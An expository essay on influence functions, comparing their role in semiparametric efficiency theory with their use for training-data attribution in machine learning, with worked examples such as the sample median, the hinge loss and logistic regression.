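# Does semiparametric influence-function theory justify training-data attribution in overparameterised neural networks?

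## Influence functions and training-data attribution

An influence function is a derivative that measures how fast a quantity, such as a population average, changes when the data distribution shifts slightly towards one observation. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s to measure how sensitive their estimates were to a few unusual observations. It later became a central tool in semiparametric statistics, which studies how to estimate a few numbers of interest while assuming little about the rest of the data distribution. It is useful there because a quantity's influence function determines how precisely a well-behaved method can estimate that quantity from a large sample.

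Training-data attribution is a newer practice from machine learning that assigns each training example a number for its effect on some behaviour of the trained model, such as its error on one test question. Practitioners use these numbers to find mislabelled examples or to decide what a dataset is worth. One popular method for computing them is also called influence functions, and its formula is derived using the same calculus.

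It is far from obvious that semiparametric influence-function theory justifies training-data attribution in large neural networks, even though the two share a name and ancestry. The theorems concern large random samples and quantities that vary smoothly with the population. A large neural network often has more adjustable weights than training examples, many settings of those weights that fit equally well, and a training procedure that involves chance. Whether the theory still justifies the attribution numbers for such a network depends on the exact assumptions behind the theory and the attribution method.

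### The derivative of a target

A target is the quantity whose dependence on the data someone wants to study. In the statistical theory, it is a rule ψ that gives a number ψ(P) for each probability distribution P in a statistical model, the set of distributions that might have produced the data. The simplest target is the population mean, ψ(P) = E[Z], where Z is one observation drawn from P. In *Semiparametric Efficiency Theory as Differential Calculus on a Space of Probability Distributions*, Nabi (2026) explains the theory as ordinary calculus with distributions in place of points.

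To differentiate, one needs a way to move. A path is a family of distributions P_ε that stays inside the model and passes through the true distribution P at ε = 0. The possible observations do not change along a path; only the probability attached to them does. In Nabi's example of a coin, the outcomes remain 0 and 1 while the probability of a 1 goes from p to p + εa. The direction of movement is the path's score,

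S(z) = d/dε log p_ε(z), evaluated at ε = 0,

where p_ε is the density of P_ε. Observations with a positive score gain probability along the path and those with a negative score lose it. Since total probability stays at one, the score averages to zero.

Along any path the target becomes an ordinary function of ε, with an ordinary derivative if it is smooth enough. A target is pathwise differentiable when a single function φ, with mean zero and finite variance, delivers that derivative for every smooth path in the model:

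d/dε ψ(P_ε) at ε = 0 equals E[φ(Z) S(Z)].

This φ is the influence function of the target, and it is analogous to a gradient. The average of φ times S gives the target's rate of change, just as the inner product of a gradient with a direction gives a function's rate of change in multivariable calculus.

For the mean, the derivative along a path is E[Z S(Z)]. Because S averages to zero, subtracting the constant ψ from Z leaves the derivative unchanged, so it equals E[(Z − ψ) S(Z)]. The influence function of the mean is therefore φ(z) = z − ψ. Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions*, recommend a quicker route to the same answer. Mixing a small share t of a point mass at z into the population changes the mean to tz + (1 − t)ψ, whose derivative in t is z − ψ. Adding a little weight at an observation therefore shifts the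 mean in proportion to the observation's distance from the mean.

If the model contains every distribution, a target has at most one influence function. A narrower model allows fewer paths, so a target can have several. Suppose the model contains only normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean μ. Every score is then a multiple of Z − μ. Adding c[(Z − μ)² − 1] to the mean's influence function, Z − μ, doesn't change any of the derivatives, because the added term is uncorrelated with Z − μ, but it raises the variance from 1 to 1 + 2c². The efficient influence function is the one with the smallest variance, which here has c = 0. Nabi describes it geometrically as the projection of any influence function for the target onto the directions that the model allows.

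### From targets to estimators

So far there has been no sample. An estimator ψ̂ computes a guess at ψ(P) from n observations Z_1, …, Z_n, and it is asymptotically linear if its error is an average of influence-function values plus a small remainder. Li and Luedtke (2021), in *Efficient Estimation under Data Fusion*, give the standard form:

ψ̂ − ψ(P) = (1/n) Σ φ(Z_i) + o_p(n^(−1/2)).

The last term is a remainder that shrinks to zero in probability even after multiplication by √n. An average of independent terms obeys the central limit theorem, so for large n the error is roughly normal with variance Var(φ)/n. The remainder is exactly zero for the sample mean, but not for most estimators.

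The theory also requires estimators to be regular, meaning that the limiting distribution of the error does not change under tiny shifts of the data distribution, of order n^(−1/2). This excludes Joseph Hodges's estimator, which equals the sample mean unless that mean is very close to zero, in which case it equals zero. It outperforms the sample mean when the true mean is exactly zero but behaves poorly when the true mean is slightly away from zero. *Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* (2020) gives such "super efficient" estimators as the reason for confining the analysis to regular, asymptotically linear ones. This restriction sacrifices little, since the most efficient regular estimator is asymptotically linear.

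For a regular estimator, the φ in the expansion must be one of the target's influence functions. Its large-sample variance therefore can't be smaller than the bound set by the efficient influence function, and an estimator that reaches this bound is called efficient. Ichimura and Newey (2015) proved in *The Influence Function of Semiparametric Estimators* that, under mild conditions, one can find the φ of an asymptotically linear estimator by differentiating its large-sample limit as a small amount of probability moves towards a single point.

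Ichimura and Newey interpret φ(z) as the influence of a single observation in the *leading term* of the expansion. The restriction to the leading term matters for attribution because the remainder need only be small compared with n^(−1/2), while deleting one example often changes an estimate by only about 1/n.

### The attribution formula

In a model with d weights θ, example i contributes a loss ℓ_i(θ), and training produces fitted weights θ̂ that minimise the mean loss over n examples. The gradient of ℓ_i at θ̂ is g_i. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the mean loss at θ̂, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The target is now a function m(θ) of the weights, commonly the model's loss on one test input.

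The number that attribution is after is the removal effect: the actual change in the target, m(θ̂ without i) − m(θ̂), when someone deletes example i and fits the model again. Statisticians know it as the leave-one-out effect. Computing it for all the examples takes n further training runs, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives this cost as the motive for using a formula instead. The attribution score is the formula's prediction of the removal effect:

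(1/n) ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_i.

The formula can be read from right to left. The gradient g_i measures how the loss on example i changes with the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts this gradient into a displacement of the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. The gradient of m then converts the displacement into a change in the target. If m is a test loss, a positive score predicts that deleting the example would raise the loss, so the example was helping.

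Sign and scaling conventions differ between papers. *Concept Influence* (2026) begins its derivation by giving an example slightly more weight, which flips the sign. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) uses the Hessian of the summed loss, which absorbs the factor 1/n.

The sample mean is a good test of the formula. It is the fitted value under the loss ½(z_i − θ)², for which g_i = −(z_i − mean) and H = 1. For m(θ) = θ, the attribution score is therefore −(z_i − mean)/n, which is −1/n times the influence function of the mean, evaluated on the sample. For example, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 have a mean of 5. Deleting 11 lowers the mean to 3.5, so the removal effect is −1.5, while the attribution score is −6/5 = −1.2.

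The score is too small in magnitude because H still includes the curvature that the deleted example contributed. The Newton-step estimate recomputes the Hessian without that example, which gives −6/4 = −1.5. This estimate is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here. Rubinstein and Hopkins explain that practitioners rarely use it at scale because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each query, while the attribution score uses the same one for all queries.

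How far the score falls short of the removal effect depends on leverage, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly an example determines its own fitted value. Each of the five numbers has leverage 1/5, so its score is 4/5 of its removal effect. In ordinary linear regression, every example's score is likewise its removal effect multiplied by 1 minus its leverage. The score is therefore close to the full removal effect when leverage is low and only a small fraction of it when leverage approaches 1.

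A more basic problem with H⁻¹ in neural networks is that it may not exist. A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples, or more than it needs to fit them exactly. An overparameterised linear model has directions in weight space along which no training loss changes, so H has no inverse. The same can happen in a singular model, where different weights give the same function, so curvature vanishes in some directions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) classifies deep neural networks as singular. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant λ to each diagonal entry of H so that the inverse exists at any minimum. The scores then depend on λ, and in a perfectly flat direction the formula divides by λ alone.

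When a network is too large to retrain n times, researchers commonly check attribution scores with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They retrain on random subsets of the data and record the target each time. The prediction for each subset is the sum of the scores of the examples it omits, and the LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded targets. An LDS of 1 means the predictions order the subsets perfectly. Halving every score leaves the LDS unchanged, so it cannot detect errors of scale. This limitation matters because Rubinstein and Hopkins describe the attribution score as capturing the qualitative pattern of a model's response to deletion but tending to underestimate its size, especially when d is large.

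### Where the two uses parted

Both uses go back to Richard von Mises, who in 1947 treated a statistic as a function of the whole data distribution and differentiated it. Frank Hampel named this derivative the influence curve in 1968. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), he used it to study the robustness of estimators and noted its connection to the jackknife, which omits each observation in turn and recomputes the estimate to see how much it varies.

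Louis Jaeckel had worked out that connection two years earlier in a Bell Laboratories memorandum. Omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, instead lowered the weight by a small amount ε and took the limit. For an estimate θ̂ that solves an equation Σ h(X_i, θ̂) = 0, he found the derivative with respect to the weight of observation k to be

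−h(X_k, θ̂) divided by the average of h₂(X_i, θ̂),

where h₂ is the derivative of h in θ. Put the gradient of a loss in the place of h, and the average of h₂ becomes H. Multiply by −1/n, the change in weight that amounts to deletion, and the result is the attribution score for a model with one parameter.

Jaeckel distinguished the derivative at the true distribution F, which nobody can compute, from the derivative at F̂, the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each observation in the sample. He treated the second as an estimate of the first and used it only to estimate the variance of θ̂, by adding up the squares of all n derivatives and dividing by n². His general theorem on that variance estimate limits the error in the derivatives on average over the population, so it can tolerate a bad derivative at a few rare observations. It therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the effect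 of one particular training example.

One line of work then studied the derivative at the true distribution. It led to the efficiency bounds described above and to estimators that use the sample average of influence-function values to correct their errors. These results concern ψ(P), a property of the population, and the weights of any model involved are a means of estimating it.

The other line of work kept to the observed sample. Dennis Cook had proposed measures of how much a regression changes when one case is removed, but in *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1984) wrote that the influence curve "may be more of a hindrance than a help" as a basis for such measures. Using the curve requires a functional of the true distribution and then a choice among many sample versions, and he thought these steps obscured the problem even in normal linear regression.

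Cook also showed that a small change of weight and a full deletion can rank the data very differently. He gave an example from linear regression in which deleting either of two cases, A or B, shifts the fitted values by the same amount. Near full weight, however, the curvatures he reports are proportional to 0.05² for A and 0.99² for B. Extrapolating these local responses to full deletion recovers 5 per cent of the shift for A and 99 per cent for B, which by the leverage rule implies a leverage of 0.95 for A and 0.01 for B. An attribution score based on the local responses would rank B far above A, although removing either has the same effect.

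According to Rubinstein and Hopkins's *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), the modern use of influence functions in machine learning began in 2017 with Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, and others then applied the formula to neural networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins write that statisticians have long used influence functions as a proof technique, whereas in attribution they are an algorithmic tool.

The two uses can succeed or fail separately. A removal effect is a definite number for one dataset and one fitting procedure, whether or not the examples are a random sample, and anyone with enough computing power can check the prediction by retraining. An efficiency bound concerns repeated samples, so no single retraining can confirm or refute it. In Cook's case A, the formula is badly wrong even for a linear regression, so an estimator's good large-sample behaviour does not by itself show that one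 example's score is accurate.

### The conditions

For an attribution score to have the backing that its name suggests, seven conditions have to hold.

- The loss is smooth. The formula uses second derivatives at θ̂, and it goes wrong if the curvature changes quickly between θ̂ and the weights after deletion. The earlier accuracy guarantees that Rubinstein and Hopkins review therefore cap the rate at which the Hessian can change.
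- The minimum is unique. If many settings of the weights minimise the loss, "the weights after deleting example i" does not pick out any one of them. A footnote in *Concept Influence* lists a unique global minimum among the usual assumptions.
- The curvature is invertible, so that H⁻¹ exists without damping. The earlier guarantees demand more than this. They require strong convexity, curvature bounded away from zero in every direction, at every possible setting of the weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins need it only near the Newton step, although to conclude that the step lands close to the refitted model they still require a convex loss.
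- There are few parameters relative to n. Classical expansions for fitted models keep d fixed while n grows. For logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, Rubinstein and Hopkins derive error rates on the assumption that d is much smaller than √n. With a million examples, that means far fewer than a thousand parameters. They expect no abrupt change beyond that point, but a network with billions of weights lies a long way past it.
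- Training runs to convergence. The formula treats θ̂ as a point where the gradient of the mean loss is zero, and engineers routinely stop earlier.
- Training is deterministic. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that random starting weights and random batches of data can produce different models from the same dataset. The difference between one run with an example and one run without it then mixes the example's effect with luck.
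- The target is differentiable. On the side of the fitted model, m needs a gradient at θ̂, which a bare right-or-wrong verdict on the model's answer does not have. On the side of the population, ψ needs an influence function with finite variance, and some natural targets have none: Hines and colleagues give the density of a continuous variable at a single point as an example, and Curth, Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Estimating Structural Target Functions using Machine Learning and Influence Functions*, make the same point about entire functions.

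## The sample median

The sample median meets every requirement of the efficiency theory, as the sample mean does, but its influence function doesn't predict the effect of deleting one observation, however large the sample.

### An efficient estimator

Let m be the population median, and suppose the population has a density f that is continuous and positive at m. To find the influence function, mix a small share t of a point mass at some x above m into the population. The original population now supplies only 1 − t of the probability, so the new median m_t must satisfy (1 − t)F(m_t) = 1/2, where F(v) is the original probability of an observation at or below v. For small t this gives F(m_t) ≈ 1/2 + t/2. Since F rises at rate f(m) near m, the median moves up by about t/(2f(m)). A point below m moves it down by the same amount, so

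φ(x) = sign(x − m) / (2f(m)).

An observation's influence depends only on which side of the median m it falls, so an observation at 100 has the same influence as one just above m. *Functional Delta Method*, a textbook chapter that derives the influence function for every quantile, warns that an extra observation exactly at the quantile has an "unstable effect".

The sample median is asymptotically linear with this φ, so for large n its variance is about 1/(4n f(m)²). *Semiparametric Models and Efficiency* (Wang, 2021) has a theorem that an asymptotically linear estimator is regular when projecting its influence function onto the directions the model allows yields the efficient influence function. A nonparametric model does not restrict the shape of the distribution, so it allows every direction. Projection therefore leaves φ unchanged, and the median is regular and efficient.

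This efficiency depends on the model. *Stein 1956* (van der Vaart and Wellner, 2021) explains that if we know the density is symmetric, we can estimate its centre as precisely as if we knew its exact shape. For normal data with variance 1, such an estimate has variance 1/n, compared with about 1.57/n for the median.

### What the expansion leaves open

Write the sample median as m plus the average of the φ(X_j) plus a remainder R. Do the same for the sample without observation i, call its remainder R₋ᵢ, and subtract. The removal effect is then

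−(φ(X_i) − φ̄)/(n − 1) + (R₋ᵢ − R),

where φ̄ is the average of φ over the full sample. The first term is of order 1/n and is essentially the attribution score. Since asymptotic linearity only makes each remainder small compared with n^(−1/2), the difference between them can be as large as the first term, or far larger. The theorem controls the sum over all observations and leaves each observation's own contribution free.

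A simple example is the mean of 10,000 observations with variance 1, rounded to the nearest multiple of n^(−3/4), which here is 0.001. The standard error of the mean is 0.01, so rounding hardly matters, and it matters less as n grows. The rounded mean is therefore still regular, with the same influence function and large-sample variance as the unrounded mean. But deleting a typical observation shifts the unrounded mean by only about 0.0001, so the rounded mean usually doesn't move at all, and when it does, it jumps by 0.001.

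The remainder at a fixed quantile is of order n^(−3/4), according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Bahadur representation*. For the median of 1,000 standard normal observations, the limiting distribution given there implies a typical remainder of about 0.009. That is less than a quarter of the median's standard error of 0.04, but about seven times the shift that the influence function predicts for one deletion. Since R and R₋ᵢ share 999 observations, much of this could cancel in the difference, but a direct calculation is needed to tell whether enough of it does.

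### Deleting one observation from 1,000

The standard normal density at its median is about 0.399, so the predicted shift is 1/(2 × 0.399 × 1,000), or about 0.00125. It is upwards for an observation in the lower half of the sample and downwards for one in the upper half.

With the 1,000 observations sorted, the sample median is the midpoint between the 500th and the 501st. Deleting any observation from the lower half makes the old 501st the median of the remaining 999, and deleting any from the upper half makes the old 500th the median. Either way, the actual shift is half the gap between the two central observations.

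That gap is random. *Jackknife variance estimator for the sample median*, a lecture note that covers the case of even n, shows that n times the gap behaves in large samples like W/f(m), where W has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The actual shift is therefore about 0.00125 × W. W is below one half in 39 per cent of samples and above 2 in 14 per cent. More data does not improve the prediction's relative accuracy. With a million observations, the predicted and actual shifts are both a thousand times smaller, but their ratio is just as random.

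All the examples in a sample share the same W. The formula gets the direction of every removal effect right, and it correctly gives all of them the same size. A rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of single deletions would be perfect in every sample, including one where the predictions are ten times too large. (When n is odd, each half of the sample has its own random factor, which still leaves the order intact.)

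The LDS would also look good because it removes many examples at a time. Deleting 100 observations from the lower half moves the median across about 50 gaps instead of half a gap. The predicted shift is 0.125, and the actual shift typically differs from it by only about 14 per cent because the gap sizes largely average out. For a single deletion, the typical error is as large as the prediction.

These predictions used the population density. The attribution formula cannot be applied to the sample alone. The sample median minimises the mean of |x_i − θ|, whose second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so H is zero and has no inverse. Jaeckel's derivative does not exist at the sample distribution either. With 1,000 observations, lowering the weight of one observation in the lower half by any amount makes the median jump to the 501st observation.

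### Repairing the jackknife

Statisticians met this problem when they used the jackknife to estimate the median's variance. The jackknife adds up the squared effects of all n single deletions, and each effect contains W, so the variance estimate contains W². Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, pointed out that the estimate therefore does not converge to the true variance. In large samples, it equals the true variance times a random factor with mean 2 and variance 20.

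In the lecture note's simulation of 10,000 samples, each with 50 observations from a logistic distribution, a nominal 95 per cent jackknife confidence interval contained the true median only 70 per cent of the time. To reach 95 per cent coverage, the interval would have to extend 15.33 jackknife standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96.

*A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* (Shao and Wu, 1989) corrects the jackknife by deleting d observations at a time. For quantiles, the variance estimate is consistent if d grows faster than √n while n − d also grows without limit. With 1,000 observations, √n is about 32, so the deleted groups need to be large. *Subsample and Half-Sample Methods* obtains consistent variance estimates for quantiles from half-samples. Efron's bootstrap, which draws n observations from the sample with replacement, also recovers the right variance.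 These methods change the weights of many observations at once, so they average over many gaps. This corrects the variance estimate but leaves the effect of a single deletion as unpredictable as before.

The alternative is to require a smoother target. A normal limit follows if the target is Hadamard differentiable at the true distribution P, which means that a linear approximation works at P even if the direction of approach varies slightly. *Functional Delta Method* also defines a stronger property, continuous differentiability, in which the derivative changes continuously with the distribution, but its results do not need it. The jackknife does need a property of this kind. Shao (1993), in *Differentiability of Statistical Functionals and Consistency of the Jackknife*, tied the method's success to the smoothness of the target. Gottlieb, in *Asymptotic equivalence of the jackknife and infinitesimal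 jackknife variance estimators for some smooth statistics*, reports that a continuous form of differentiability defined by Shao is sufficient.

One of Gottlieb's own conditions shows why extra smoothness helps with single examples. He requires that for any two distributions q and q′ close to P,

T(q′) = T(q) + (the derivative of T at q, applied to q′ − q) + a remainder of at most C‖q′ − q‖^(1+h).

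Here T is the target, C and h are positive constants, and ‖q′ − q‖ is the largest difference between the two cumulative distribution functions. Let q be the distribution of the full sample and q′ the distribution of the sample without observation i. These differ by at most 1/n, so for every i the remainder is at most C/n^(1+h), which is negligible compared with an effect of order 1/n.

The median has a good linear approximation at P but none between two neighbouring samples. A smoothly trimmed mean does satisfy Gottlieb's condition. It averages the sorted observations with weights that fall gradually to zero before the extremes, so the result does not depend on just one gap between observations.

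### Continuous and discontinuous loss derivatives

Víšek (1996), in *Sensitivity Analysis of M-Estimates*, proved a similar contrast for regression. He studied a fixed number of coefficients, chosen to minimise a sum of losses that each depend on one residual, with independent random errors. If the derivative of the loss is continuous, n times the change in the coefficients when one observation is deleted equals the influence formula plus a term that shrinks to zero in probability. The factor is n rather than √n, so the result holds at the scale of a single removal effect. The derivative may have a few kinks, so the loss need not have a second derivative everywhere.

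Víšek cautions that the result applies to each example separately and may not apply to the largest error among all n. If each score has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, a dataset of a million examples will have 10,000 such scores on average. This limits the result's usefulness when searching a whole dataset for its few most influential examples.

Minimising the absolute-error loss gives the regression version of the median, and the derivative of this loss jumps from −1 to 1. For this loss, Víšek found an additional random term that is of the same order as the formula's prediction and does not vanish as n grows. His proof assumes that the equations defining the fitted coefficients still hold approximately after the deletion, which he thought could be too optimistic in practice.

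He invented a dataset of 12 points, lying roughly along two crossing lines, to show what can go wrong. The absolute-error fit to all 12 has slope 1.0 and intercept 0. Deleting the point (0.5, 0.5) changes the slope to −0.8 and the intercept to −0.2. The fit changes this much because the two lines are nearly tied on the full data, with absolute errors that add up to 10.00 for the first and 10.09 for the second. The deleted point lies on the first line and 1.1 above the second, so deleting it leaves the first total at 10.00 and lowers the second to 8.99.

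Real data showed the same pattern more weakly. Víšek compared absolute error with Huber's loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones, on 16 measurements of engine knock. Deleting the most influential case lowered the coefficient on the air-to-fuel ratio from 2.47 to 1.50 under absolute error, but only from 1.79 to 1.64 under Huber's loss. In crime data for 47 US states, he deleted the state that most affected the absolute-error fit. The coefficient on education changed from −0.018 to 0.250 under absolute error and from 0.241 to 0.248 under Huber's loss, though choosing the state this way somewhat exaggerates the difference.

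### The hinge loss

Some machine-learning losses also have corners. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's output multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1. The loss is zero when s is at least 1 and rises linearly as s falls below 1. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, tested the attribution formula on a linear SVM that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. They picked a test image the model had misclassified, found the 100 training images with the most influence on the loss on that image, and retrained the model with each one left out in turn.

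"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" first set the derivatives at the hinge loss's corner to zero and applied the influence formula directly. The predicted changes were considerably larger in magnitude than the actual ones. The hinge loss has no curvature on either side of its corner, so the only curvature left in the Hessian H came from a penalty of 0.005‖w‖² on the weights w. This penalty contributes 0.01 in every direction, so H⁻¹ multiplies every gradient by 100. In the real model, images near the corner limit how far the weights can move, because their loss starts or stops contributing as they cross it. The formula misses this limit because a second derivative of zero doesn't show how close an image is to the corner.

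Koh and Liang then replaced the hinge in the formula with a smooth curve,

t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t shrinks to zero. They kept the SVM's original weights and used the smooth curve only to calculate the scores. With t = 0.001, the predictions closely matched the effects of retraining with the ordinary hinge loss, and the Pearson correlation between the two was 0.95. With t = 0.1 the correlation was still 0.91. *Approximate Leave-One-Out for High-Dimensional Non-Differentiable Learning Problems* (2018) takes the idea to its limit by deriving the prediction for a smoothed loss and then letting the smoothing vanish. It offers only a heuristic argument that the result is close to the true effect of deletion.

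Smoothing works because it restores the missing curvature. Almost all of the smooth curve's bend lies within a few multiples of t of the corner, so H now depends on how many training images lie there. Smoothing the absolute-error loss does the same for the median. Its curvature becomes an estimate of 2f(m), and the formula again predicts a shift of about 0.00125 for 1,000 normal observations. This prediction is still wrong by the factor W, because the actual median jumps across a single random gap. The SVM is easier because its penalty gives the training objective curvature in every direction, which prevents the model's weights from jumping when one image's weight in the objective changes slightly.

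## Logistic regression with few parameters

The hinge loss causes trouble because all its curvature sits at a single corner. Logistic regression replaces the corner with a smooth bend. It predicts a yes-or-no label y, coded as +1 or −1, from a vector x of d features, and its loss on one example is

ℓ(θ) = log(1 + exp(−y θᵀx)).

This loss has derivatives of every order and is convex in the weights θ. The fitted weights are unique and the Hessian H is invertible if no feature is a linear combination of the others and no setting of the weights separates the yes examples from the no examples. Both conditions usually hold when there are many examples and few features. A good optimiser then reaches the same minimum from any starting point. If the target is also smooth, as the loss on a test example is, all seven conditions for the attribution formula hold.

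### Deriving the formula

Give each example j a multiplier w_j, and let θ̂(w) be the weights that minimise the mean of w_j ℓ_j(θ). Setting every multiplier to 1 gives the original fit, and lowering w_i to 0 deletes example i. The gradient is zero at the minimum, so

(1/n) Σ w_j ∇ℓ_j(θ̂(w)) = 0.

This step uses the unique minimum, without which θ̂(w) would not be a function of the multipliers, and it needs training to have converged.

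The implicit function theorem describes when an equation like this determines θ̂ as a smooth function of w near the original multipliers. The left-hand side must be continuously differentiable, which is where the smoothness of the loss comes in, and its matrix of derivatives in θ must be invertible. That matrix is H. Differentiating the equation with respect to w_i then gives

(1/n) g_i + H (dθ̂/dw_i) = 0, so dθ̂/dw_i = −(1/n) H⁻¹ g_i.

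Deleting example i changes w_i by −1, so the predicted change in the weights is (1/n) H⁻¹ g_i. Multiplying this by the gradient of the target m gives the attribution score.

The derivative is exact, but using it to estimate the effect of deleting a training example is an approximation, because the implicit function theorem covers only multipliers close to 1 and deletion sets the multiplier to 0. Koh and Liang derive the same formula by expanding the zero-gradient equation and dropping small terms, and they call their derivation "not fully rigorous".

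For logistic regression, let q_i be the probability that the fitted model gives to the wrong label on example i. The gradient is g_i = −y_i q_i x_i, and the score for the loss on a test example becomes

(1/n) y_test y_i q_test q_i (x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x_i).

An example that the model already classifies correctly with confidence has a small q_i and so a small score. The factor H⁻¹ gives more influence to examples that point in directions where the rest of the data vary little. Koh and Liang showed the effect of omitting this factor when classifying handwritten 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so x_testᵀ x_i is never negative either, and without H⁻¹ every training image with the same label as the test image appears helpful. The full formula correctly identifies many of those images as harmful.

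The smallest logistic regression has no features and a single weight, the log-odds of a yes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are yes. The fitted log-odds are log(100/900), and deleting one yes changes them to log(99/900), so the removal effect is log(0.99), or −0.01005. In the formula, g = −0.9 and H = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which gives a score of −0.01, an error of about half a per cent.

Now suppose only one of the 1,000 labels is yes. The score for deleting it is −1. But the remaining labels are all no, so the loss has no minimum and the refitted log-odds diverge to minus infinity. The prediction fails completely even though every condition held at the original fit. An accuracy guarantee therefore has to control the curvature away from θ̂ as well as at it.

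### The same formula in the population

Statisticians call an estimator that minimises an average loss an M-estimator. Its target is θ*, the weights that minimise the expected loss E[ℓ(Z, θ)] over the population. Mixing a small share of a point mass at z into the population and repeating the derivation gives

φ(z) = −H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*),

where H* is the Hessian of the expected loss at θ*. This is the influence function of semiparametric theory. It also appears in the expansion of the estimator. Expanding the sample's zero-gradient equation around θ* gives

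(1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(Z_i, θ*) + H*(θ̂ − θ*) ≈ 0,

and solving for θ̂ − θ* gives the average of φ(Z_i). The two routes agree, as Ichimura and Newey's theorem implies. If the model allows every distribution, θ̂ is also efficient, for the same reason as the median. This holds even when the labels do not follow a logistic curve, in which case θ* describes the best logistic approximation to them.

Putting the sample in place of the population turns θ* into θ̂ and H* into H:

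φ_n(z) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The attribution score is −(1/n) ∇mᵀ φ_n(z_i). Here, the influence functions used in semiparametric theory and in training-data attribution are the same formula, evaluated at two different distributions.

Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, measured how fast the sample version approaches the population version. They proved that with high probability the squared distance between φ_n(z) and φ(z) is at most of order

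p*² / (μ* n),

up to logarithms, in units that adjust for the curvature of the loss. Here p* is an effective number of parameters, which equals d when the labels do follow the logistic model, and μ* is the smallest curvature of the expected loss in any direction. The distance itself therefore shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

The proof by Fisher and colleagues requires the curvature of each example's loss to change gradually and extreme gradients and Hessians to be rare. They checked that logistic regression meets these requirements when the features are bounded and H* is invertible. In simulations with nine features, the squared error fell in proportion to 1/n, consistent with the bound. The pattern was less regular on two real datasets, of about 20,000 and 50,000 people, though the bound still held in every case. They suspect the irregularity arose because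 they had to use the full dataset in place of the unknown population.

This convergence depends on d staying small relative to n. When the two are comparable, the effect of deleting an example depends on all the other examples (Cui, 2026, *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*) and no longer converges to a fixed function of that example.

For attribution, the sample influence function is a better guide than the population version, because removing a point changes the fit to the observed dataset, and the sample version uses that dataset's curvature. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels with 100 yeses, if the true probability of a yes is 0.11, the sample contains ten fewer yeses than expected. The population influence function then predicts that deleting a yes will change the log-odds by −1/110, or −0.00909. The actual change is −0.01005, so this prediction is off by almost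 10 per cent, while the sample version is off by half a per cent.

### Bounding the error for one deletion

Asymptotic linearity does not guarantee this accuracy, because removing one example can still change the remainder by as much as the whole removal effect, as happens for the median. The accuracy also depends on controlling the curvature. Strong convexity prevents a small change in the data from moving the minimum far. If the Hessian is Lipschitz, it changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, so the curvature at θ̂ remains a good approximation to the curvature at the refitted weights.

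Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, proved an accuracy bound of this kind for a fixed dataset, without assuming that it is a random sample. They require the inverse Hessian to be bounded at every permitted setting of the weights, but the Hessian needs to be Lipschitz only near θ̂. They also require the mean squares of the gradients and second derivatives to be bounded. For any fixed number of deletions, the error in the predicted weights is then at most a constant times

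(largest gradient)² / n².

If the gradients stay bounded as n grows, the error is of order 1/n² and the removal effect is of order 1/n, so the relative error shrinks like 1/n. The bound holds for every choice of deleted examples at once, whereas Víšek's result covers one example at a time. If only the mean square of the gradients is bounded, the error bound weakens to order 1/n, the same order as the removal effect.

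Giordano and colleagues note that their theorem does not show that the approximation converges to any population quantity, which would take stronger assumptions. They regard this as a strength, partly because a machine-learning problem may have no well-defined population. So even where both theories apply, the guarantee for attribution comes from studying how the minimum of one particular function moves when that function changes slightly, not from efficiency theory.

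Their bound also assumes an exact minimum. In a genomics application, Giordano and colleagues found that common optimisers often stopped where the gradient was still fairly large, and that the approximation did not work very well at those points.

The global curvature condition is poorly suited to logistic regression because the curvature has no positive lower bound over all possible weights. Each example adds curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of a yes. This factor falls exponentially as the weights grow and the predictions approach certainty.

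Adding a penalty proportional to λ‖θ‖² restores a lower bound on the curvature, but in practice that bound is very small. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, proved a bound on the error of the Newton-step estimate that grows like 1/(σ + λ)³, where σ is the smallest curvature of the unpenalised loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that with n examples and d features, the penalty that gives the best predictions shrinks roughly like d/n. They calculate that the older bounds for k deletions then have order k²n/d², so they get worse with more data. With a million examples, 100 features and one deletion, k²n/d² is 100, whereas the actual change in the weights is about 0.00001.

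### Curvature near the Newton step

Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid the problem by looking only at the region where the refitted weights should be. They take one Newton step from θ̂ on the loss of the remaining examples. If that loss were quadratic, the gradient at the end of the step would be zero. Otherwise some gradient remains, and its size depends on how much the Hessian changes along the step. C denotes an upper bound on its size.

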